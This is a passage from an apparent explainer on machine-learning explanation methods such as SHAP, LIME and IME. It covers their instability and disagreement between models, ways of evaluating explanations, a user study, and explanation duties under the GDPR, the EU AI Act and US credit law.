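In the earlier formula for a linear model, φ = β(x − mean), the mean comes from the background data. Suppose the bank's model adds 0.01 to the predicted probability of repayment for every 1,000 of income, and Ana earns 40,000.

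| Background data | Average income | Contribution of Ana's income |
|---|---|---|
| all applicants | 30,000 | +0.10 |
| approved applicants only | 45,000 | −0.05 |

The model and Ana's prediction are the same in both rows. Her income helped her relative to applicants in general but counted against her relative to those the bank approved. The bank could truthfully give her either explanation, as long as it named the comparison group.

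A bank could abuse this freedom by choosing a background group that resembles the applicant, which would make an embarrassing feature seem harmless.

### Running the same method twice

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs with identical settings can give different coefficients. Suppose LIME explains the patient with both symptoms using only ten copies, all four combinations of symptoms are equally likely, and every copy has the same weight. With many copies, each coefficient would be close to +1. But in about 5% of runs, the ten copies include every combination except the one with neither symptom, and both coefficients are then −3.

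Ten copies is far too few in practice. Krishna and colleagues used 3,000 for their tabular data, after checking that more copies made little difference. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but only hides the variation.

A different background sample can also change a feature's SHAP contribution, and even reverse its sign. In the linear model above, suppose an applicant earns 31,000, so her income contributes +0.01. If incomes have a standard deviation of 15,000 and the analyst draws 100 background applicants, their average income will exceed 31,000 about a quarter of the time, making her income's contribution negative. Exact calculation from a fixed background removes both kinds of variation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports identical results from ten TreeSHAP runs on the same input.

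### Different models with the same prediction

Retraining or replacing the model can change an explanation even if the prediction stays the same. The cRedundant comparison showed this for one data set, and Thackshanaramana's study covers 24. For each data set, he trained four types of tree ensemble and a logistic regression, and kept the test instances that all five models put in the same class (about 68% of the total). He then compared the models' SHAP explanations in pairs. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35% of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree ensembles, but only 0.42 between an ensemble and the logistic regression.

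On the COMPAS data, XGBoost (a boosted tree ensemble) and logistic regression both rated some defendants as high-risk. According to the explanations, XGBoost's rating was mainly due to prior convictions, while the regression's was mainly due to age.

This is good evidence that models can reach the same decision in different ways, but Thackshanaramana probably overstates how much the type of model matters. Two models that choose the same class may give it probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95, so their contributions add up to different totals. The regression was also less accurate, at 79% compared with about 82% for the ensembles. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the ensembles and KernelSHAP for the regression. If the two programs hid features differently, some of the disagreement came from the explanation methods.

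He tried to rule out random variation in training by comparing pairs of XGBoost models trained with different seeds. Each pair's explanations had a correlation of exactly 1, so he concludes that training randomness explains none of the gap. However, XGBoost's default settings use every row and every feature for each tree, so the models in each pair were probably identical. Neural networks do start from random values, and in a separate comparison, 34% of neural network pairs had correlations below 0.5, not far below the 40% to 49% for pairs of different model types.

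The differences between such models may concern only inputs that never occur, as with the earlier models x₁ and 11x₁ − 10x₂.

### Can one ranking suit every good model?

A preprint by three independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), *The Attribution Impossibility*, argues that no ranking of features can suit all the good models when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. It concerns model-level importance, such as the mean absolute SHAP value. The authors define three properties:

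- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher importance.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

Suppose an applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio are collinear. One trained model gives income more importance, and another, trained with a different seed, gives the ratio more. A complete ranking must put one first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the second model. But a ranking that is faithful to the second model must put the ratio first, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once. The same argument applies to the contributions to a single prediction if two models put them in opposite orders.

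The proof is deliberately simple, but it is harder to establish that two such models exist. Caraker and colleagues call their existence the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The property plausibly holds for interchangeable features, because a training procedure that treats them alike should favour each half the time. Correlation alone is not enough. If income predicts repayment much better than a correlated debt ratio does, every good model may rank income first, and the conflict doesn't arise for that pair.

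The imbalance within each model can be large for boosted trees. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier trees, so whichever feature the first tree selects supplies most of the information that the two features share. By the preprint's formula, a boosted model with a correlation of ρ between the features should split on the favoured feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as on the other, or about 5.3 times when ρ = 0.9. The measured ratio was only 2.0 for trees with one split and 1.3 for trees of depth three. A random forest trains each tree separately, so the imbalance shrinks as the forest grows, but two nearly equal importances can still easily swap places.

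The preprint's remedy, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), is to train many models and average each feature's importance over them. Interchangeable features then get nearly equal averages, and the analyst reports a tie. In simulations with correlations of 0.5 to 0.9, the order of two correlated features differed between single models in 16% to 19% of comparisons. Averaging over 25 models reduced this to between 3% and 4%.

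DASH doesn't give a complete ranking, because it doesn't rank one of two interchangeable features above the other. It also doesn't describe the model in use. If a bank's model gives income an importance of 0.2 and the debt ratio 0, but an equally good model does the reverse, DASH's average is 0.1 for each. That average fairly summarizes what the data support, but it misdescribes the bank's model. For someone debugging a particular model, Caraker and colleagues recommend showing that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

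The number of models needed depends on how close the features are. To keep the risk of a wrong order at 5%, the preprint gives

M ≥ 2.71 σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average difference between the two importances and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. If σ is twice Δ, 11 models are enough. For the closest pair in a breast cancer data set, the formula requires about 120. The models also have to differ from one another. The preprint's short code example changes only the seed of a default XGBoost model, so an analyst who copies it may average 25 identical models unless she turns on random sampling of rows or features.

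Caraker and colleagues used Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, to check their proofs that the three properties conflict once two models rank the same features in opposite orders. The check doesn't establish that models trained on collinear data will produce such opposite rankings. Their argument for that relies on an informal claim that two collinear features almost never have exactly equal importance, but boosting as they describe it produces exact ties in groups of three or more features.

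The formulas for boosted trees depend on further assumptions. One is that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it, which was only roughly true in the experiments. Lean checks what follows from these assumptions, but not the assumptions themselves or the survey, in which 68% of 77 public data sets had unstable rankings.

The preprint also claims that every method must either follow a single model or report ties, but this leaves out methods that report probabilities or intervals. An analyst could instead report that income ranked first in 13 of 25 models, which is more informative than reporting a tie.

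### How could anyone tell which explanation is right?

Agreement between models is one possible guide to whether to trust an explanation. Thackshanaramana proposes a score that averages the rank correlations between several models' explanations of the same instance. When four models had a score above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the score was below 0.5. A low score is a useful warning, but a high one doesn't show that the explanation is right. For example, several classifiers trained on the same newsgroup messages could all rely on the word "Posting".

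Sarpong and Commey consider the question of which of two explanations is correct usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. This is true of the choice between a gradient and a Shapley value. But an estimated Shapley value can be far from the exact one, and even an exact Shapley value can be the wrong answer if the question is how steeply the prediction changes with a feature.

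One way to look for such errors is to explain a model whose formula is known and check whether the method misses a feature the model uses or credits one the model ignores. But the formula determines only the predictions, so the designer of the test still has to decide which contributions are correct. If the designer chooses the coefficients of 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, the gradient gets a perfect score and SHAP gets a lower one because it gives x₂ = −1/10 a positive contribution. If the designer chooses β(x − mean), SHAP gets the perfect score instead.

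Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, address this by defining a separate right answer for each family of methods. They use the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of a moving fluid in which small differences in the starting state can grow quickly:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

In one study, researchers trained a neural network to forecast x, y and z a quarter of a time unit ahead, and it explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data. They then used the equations alone to calculate reference values for three families of explanation: sensitivities, contributions whose reference point is built into the method, and contributions with a baseline that the user chooses. They conclude that the families measure different things rather than approximating a single true explanation. The families differed most in the sign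 of the influence.

The term xy in the last equation shows why. At x = 4 and y = 3, the term's sensitivity to x is 3, while gradient × input gives x a contribution of 12. With a baseline of zeros, SHAP and integrated gradients both give x a contribution of 6, half of the product.

Higgs and colleagues also found that the network's sensitivities and contributions could differ most from the physical references where its forecasts were best. The cause may be the network rather than the explanations, although their summary for general readers describes the explanations as least reliable there. Suppose the true relationship is f(x) = x and a model has learned x + 0.01 sin(1000x). The model's error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. Where the slope is −9, a method that reports −9 describes the model correctly, even though the true slope is 1. A comparison with the physical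 system therefore tests the model and the explanation method together. To test the method alone, an analyst has to compare its output with the model's response to small changes in the input.

Deletion-based scores need no known formula. An evaluator deletes features in the order an explanation ranks them and records how quickly the prediction falls. A steep early fall is supposed to show that the explanation ranks the important features highly. But the evaluator must replace each deleted value with something, and many of the methods under test differ in how they make that same choice.

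SHAP can rank features differently depending on the baseline. For example, the model f = x₁ + x₂ predicts 8 for the instance x₁ = 3, x₂ = 5. With a baseline of zeros, the contributions are 3 and 5, so x₂ ranks first. With a baseline of the feature averages, which are 0 and 5 here, the contributions are 3 and 0, so x₁ ranks first.

| Replacement for the deleted value | Prediction without x₁ | Prediction without x₂ |
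|---|---|---|
| zero | 5 | 3 |
| average | 5 | 8 |

Each explanation does better when the evaluator replaces deleted features with the baseline that explanation used. If she fills in zeros, deleting x₂ causes the larger fall, which favors the first explanation. If she fills in averages, the second does better.

Retraining the model after each deletion avoids artificial replacement values. But, as with LOCO, it can make a feature the original model relies on seem unimportant if another feature can substitute for it. Krishna and colleagues add that people who need an explanation often cannot retrain the model because they have no access to it.

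Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares faithfulness metrics on tabular data and notes that there are so many of them that users are unsure how to choose a method.

A deletion score is most informative when the deletion could really happen. If a sensor reads 0 when it fails, an engineer can replace its readings with 0 and check which explanation best predicts the change in the output. An applicant's age on a loan application has no such natural replacement, so the evaluator has to decide whom to compare the applicant with before interpreting the score.

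## Who needs which level of explanation, and does it help them?

A refused loan applicant and the bank's auditor need different explanations of the same model. The table lists the questions that five groups of users usually ask.

| User | Typical question | Level | Suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person affected by a decision | Why did the bank refuse me, and what could I change? | instance | contributions for the first part, new predictions with changed inputs for the second |
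| Professional checking one case | Should I act on this prediction? | instance | contributions, compared with what she knows about the case |
| Developer looking for faults | Has the model learned something it shouldn't have? | both | explanations of suspicious predictions, then a check of how many others share the fault |
| Auditor | What drives the decisions overall? | model | measures of the output, such as Shapley effects |
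| Scientist studying the data | Which features carry information about the outcome? | model | measures of the error, such as conditional permutation importance |

The professional has an advantage over everyone else in the table because she may know things about the case that aren't in the model's data. Suppose Ana's loan officer sees that missed payments contributed −0.30 to Ana's prediction, and knows that the bank recorded those payments wrongly. She can set the prediction aside. A ranking of the features that matter most across all applicants would not have shown her how much those payments affected Ana's prediction.

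Developers often need to move between the levels. Explaining a single prediction revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", but it took a count over the training messages to show how widespread the problem was. An auditor may instead start with a model-level finding and move to the files of particular applicants.

Sometimes a program, rather than a person, uses the explanations. Robnik-Šikonja describes work by Demšar and Bosnić, who use EXPLAIN and IME to monitor models that receive a constant stream of new data. Their program treats a change in the feature contributions as a sign of concept drift, a change in the relationship between the features and the outcome. It uses explanations of single predictions to assess the whole model.

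### The experiment with 122 students

Developers of explanation methods used to evaluate them mainly by inspecting examples or asking experts' opinions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted a more objective test, so they followed a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues, in which 51 postgraduate students worked with decision tables, decision trees and written rules, and did best with the tables. The idea behind such tests is that someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output.

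Each student completed two sets of predictions with pencil and paper, with eight minutes per set. In each set, they got seven labelled instances with three features each and had to predict the output for four more. The first set had no explanations, while the second also showed the contribution of every feature value in the seven labelled instances.

There were two tasks. In one, the output was the number of times a cricket chirps per minute, which depended only on the temperature and not on the cricket's length or the humidity. In the other, it was the percentage of insects killed by an insecticide, which depended on the type and amount but not on the temperature. These are the labelled instances for the insecticide task:

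| Type | Amount (ml) | Temperature | Killed | φ type | φ amount | φ temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 21 | 27% | −31 | +11 | 0 |
| A | 250 | 21 | 2% | −25 | −20 | 0 |
| B | 280 | 22 | 12% | −7 | −28 | 0 |
| B | 600 | 20 | 70% | +3 | +20 | 0 |
| B | 800 | 22 | 75% | +4 | +24 | 0 |
| C | 250 | 21 | 56% | +31 | −22 | 0 |
| C | 200 | 19 | 40% | +28 | −35 | 0 |

Subtracting the contributions from the output gives 47 in every row, which is the average prediction. A student could use this to predict the effect of 600 ml of type A. Type A contributes about −28 and 600 ml contributes +20, so the estimate is 47 − 28 + 20 = 39%. The correct answer was 30%. The estimate is off because the type and the amount interact, but it is a good start for a student who has eight minutes and works by hand. The student can also ignore the temperature, because its contributions are zero.

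In the first design, 56 first-year computer science students did the same task twice, first without explanations and then with them. In the second, 52 first-year students and 14 fourth-year students with data mining experience did one task without explanations and then a different task with them. The task each student got first was chosen at random.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko ranked the students' errors on each test instance, so a lower average rank means better predictions. The last column below shows the chance, calculated from the ranks, that a randomly chosen prediction made with explanations was closer to the truth than a randomly chosen one made without them. If explanations made no difference, the chance would be 50%.

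| Students | Task | Students per condition | Average rank without | Average rank with | Chance of being closer with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year, same task twice | crickets | 28 | 36.00 | 20.00 | 79% |
| First-year, same task twice | insecticide | 28 | 29.50 | 26.50 | 55% |
| First-year, different tasks | crickets | 26 | 30.75 | 21.25 | 68% |
| First-year, different tasks | insecticide | 26 | 28.25 | 23.75 | 59% |
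| Fourth-year, different tasks | crickets | 7 | 7.75 | 6.62 | 58% |
| Fourth-year, different tasks | insecticide | 7 | 8.30 | 5.70 | 69% |

Students did better with explanations in all six comparisons. Štrumbelj and Kononenko conclude that contributions are a useful form of explanation for non-experts.

### How much the experiment shows

The first design can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of practice, because students who see the same seven instances for another eight minutes would probably improve anyway. The second design was meant to fix this by comparing two groups of students on the same task, one with explanations and one without, so nobody could benefit from having seen the instances before.

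But the explanations still always came second. Students who got them had already spent eight minutes on a similar task and may have learned to look for features that don't matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko acknowledge that the students could have matured during the experiment, but consider this unlikely because the tasks were simple and the time was short. But people improve quickly at simple tasks. A group that did both tasks without explanations would have shown how much practice alone helped.

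The reported p-values also look too small. For the cricket task in the first design, the paper gives 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but the Wilcoxon test it used can't produce a value below about 4 × 10⁻⁹ for 28 pairs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko probably counted each student's four predictions as separate observations. A student who has worked out the rule will tend to get all four right, so the predictions are not independent and the evidence is weaker than it appears. This matters most for the fourth-year students, because there were only seven in each condition.

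Anyone repeating the experiment should also check the published test instances. According to the paper, type C is stronger than type B, yet 400 ml of C kills 2% of the insects and 100 ml of B kills 94%. The two outcomes seem to be swapped. Another instance uses a type D that appears nowhere else.

Both tasks were also very easy to explain. Chirps depend linearly on one feature, so EXPLAIN would have given the same contributions as IME. The experiment therefore supports showing people contributions, but provides little evidence about IME's more complicated way of calculating them. With 30 features or strong interactions, the students could not have worked out the rule from seven rows.

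The students also used instance-level explanations in an unusual way, combining seven of them to answer a model-level question, how the model behaves in general. The results suggest that a few well-chosen examples can teach people a simple model, but they don't show whether explaining a single prediction would help a doctor treat a patient or help an applicant understand why she was refused.

### Early use by doctors and sales staff

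In one project, the Ljubljana group and its partners predicted whether breast cancer would return and explained each prediction with IME. Robnik-Šikonja reports that oncologists found the explanations useful and agreed with the feature contributions.

The oncologists' agreement with the explanations is encouraging but ambiguous. If they already knew how each feature affects the risk, a matching explanation gives them a reason to trust the model but little new information. An explanation they disagreed with could have been more valuable, because it would have pointed to a fault in the model or to something they had overlooked. Their agreement also doesn't show that the explanations improved any treatment.

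Bohanec and colleagues used EXPLAIN and IME in forecasting whether a company would win a business-to-business sales contract. Sales staff could compare the explanations with their assumptions about a deal, and change the deal's features to see how the forecast responded. The methods suit this "what-if" use well as long as staff rely on the new forecast, because the original contributions don't show which changes would alter the forecast.

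In a later paper, Bohanec and colleagues addressed companies' reluctance to accept machine learning. They combined accurate models with general explanation methods, and according to Robnik-Šikonja this reduced error and supported decision makers efficiently. That is closer to what a company needs to know than whether users liked the explanations. However, some of the reduction in error may come from the models' accuracy rather than the explanations.

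Pregeljc and colleagues studied how the quality of a company's organisation relates to its economic results. Their best models were random forests and neural networks, which people without technical training found hard to interpret. Experts who reviewed the work agreed that the explanations were useful and made it easier to compare different types of model. Robnik-Šikonja adds that without explanations, people often neglect such models in favour of weaker but more transparent ones. An explanation could therefore help by making a more accurate model acceptable, even if nobody uses it to judge a single prediction.

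Transparent models can also be hard to understand. In a user study by Piltaver and colleagues, how well people understood a decision tree depended mainly on the depth of the deepest leaf they needed to answer a question. A large tree may therefore need explaining almost as much as a neural network.

### Trust is not the same as better decisions

Štrumbelj and Kononenko give two reasons for explaining a complex model: to understand it better and to increase the user's trust in it. But more trust helps only when the model is right.

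Suppose a doctor's own diagnoses are right for 75 of 100 patients, and a model's are right for 80. If explanations persuade her to accept every prediction, she gets 80 right. If they instead help her correct half of the model's 20 mistakes, without making her doubt any correct predictions, she gets 90 right. The first kind of explanation would probably score higher in a survey of how much she trusts the model.

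Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists trusted SHAP's output too much and often misread it. Part of a data scientist's job is to find faults in models, so we can't assume that a loan officer or a patient would do better.

A good test of whether explanations help would therefore compare three groups: people who decide alone, people who see only the model's prediction, and people who see the prediction with its explanation. Without the second group, we can't tell whether an improvement came from the explanation or from the prediction alone. The test should also include cases where the model is wrong and measure how many decisions are right. The 2014 experiment did none of this because it was designed to measure how well the students understood a model, and they never had to decide whether a prediction was wrong.

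### A refused phone contract

The law sometimes requires explanations, whether or not they improve decisions. In the European Union, this duty comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them is based solely on automated processing and affects them significantly. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

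The case began when a mobile phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result, the firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good.

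Even if the statement about equal weighting was true, CK could not have learned from it what counted against her, because two features with equal weights can have contributions with opposite signs, even in a linear model.

An expert appointed by the court in Vienna recommended giving CK much more: her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also recommended that the firm give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

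The Court of Justice took a different view of what makes an explanation meaningful. It held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so that they can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, but a firm can't refuse to explain a decision because its model is complex.

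The Viennese court had also asked whether CK should learn how much each input influenced her rating, which is close to asking for a list of contributions. The Court of Justice didn't rule on this separately, but suggested that the Viennese court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

A list of contributions probably wouldn't meet this standard by itself. It could help CK see what counted against her, and it is shorter than a formula. But it doesn't describe a procedure or provide the comparison that the Court suggested. To give Ana such a comparison, the bank would have to run its model again with, say, one fewer missed payment, and tell her whether the prediction reaches 0.70.

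The Court wants people to understand which of their personal data a firm used, and the choice of value function affects whether contributions show this correctly. Conditional contributions can be non-zero for data that the model does not take as input, so they could mislead people. Marginal contributions avoid this error, but they can still be non-zero for an input that the model uses only for other people, such as business profits when the applicant is an employee. A firm that reports contributions should therefore say which inputs its model takes and whom it compared the applicant with.

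An applicant can't check the numbers herself. In CK's case, the Viennese court had clear indications that the information she received was false. If a firm believes the necessary information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A national law can't exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. An authority that can query the model and has the background data could recalculate the contributions, so they are easier to verify than a written summary.

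Contributions can also reveal more than a firm expects. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is β(x − mean), so two applicants with different incomes can compare their explanations and work out both the weight of income and the average income in the background data.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The law firm Cobalt lists assessing creditworthiness among the uses covered.

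Article 86 also covers decisions that aren't fully automated. If a loan officer refuses Ana after looking at her predicted probability, she may have a right to an explanation even where the GDPR's rule on automated decisions doesn't apply. The bank has the duty to explain because it uses the system, whoever developed it. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

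A list of contributions covers only part of what Article 86 requires. It can help identify the main elements behind the prediction of 0.55. But it can't show that the bank refuses everyone below 0.70, whether the loan officer was free to overrule the model, or whether she had reasons of her own. These facts are about the decision, not the model, so no method that only queries the model can supply them.

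It is less clear when this right began to apply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, under "Remedies", as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, and the amending law (Council of the EU, 2026) leaves its wording unchanged.

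Article 86 therefore appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. A bank could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until December 2027, while an applicant could reply that the article refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already exists.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

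In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long required a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, or what she could change.

A list of contributions fits this duty better than the other two. The official commentary on the regulation describes two methods, both close to this one, for choosing the reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. If the score is a sum of separate factors, these differences are exactly the contributions of an additive model, calculated with two different sets of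 background data.

The commentary accepts both methods, but they can give different reasons because the sign of a contribution can change with the comparison group. This happened with Ana's income, which could be a reason for her refusal under one method and count in her favour under the other.

The law is stricter about which factors a lender may name. The reasons must relate only to factors that the scoring system used, which again makes conditional contributions risky. The lender also may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. Ranking the negative contributions is a reasonable way to meet this requirement for an additive score. But in a model with strong interactions, a decisive feature can have a contribution of zero, so a lender that reports only the largest negative contributions could omit a legally required reason.
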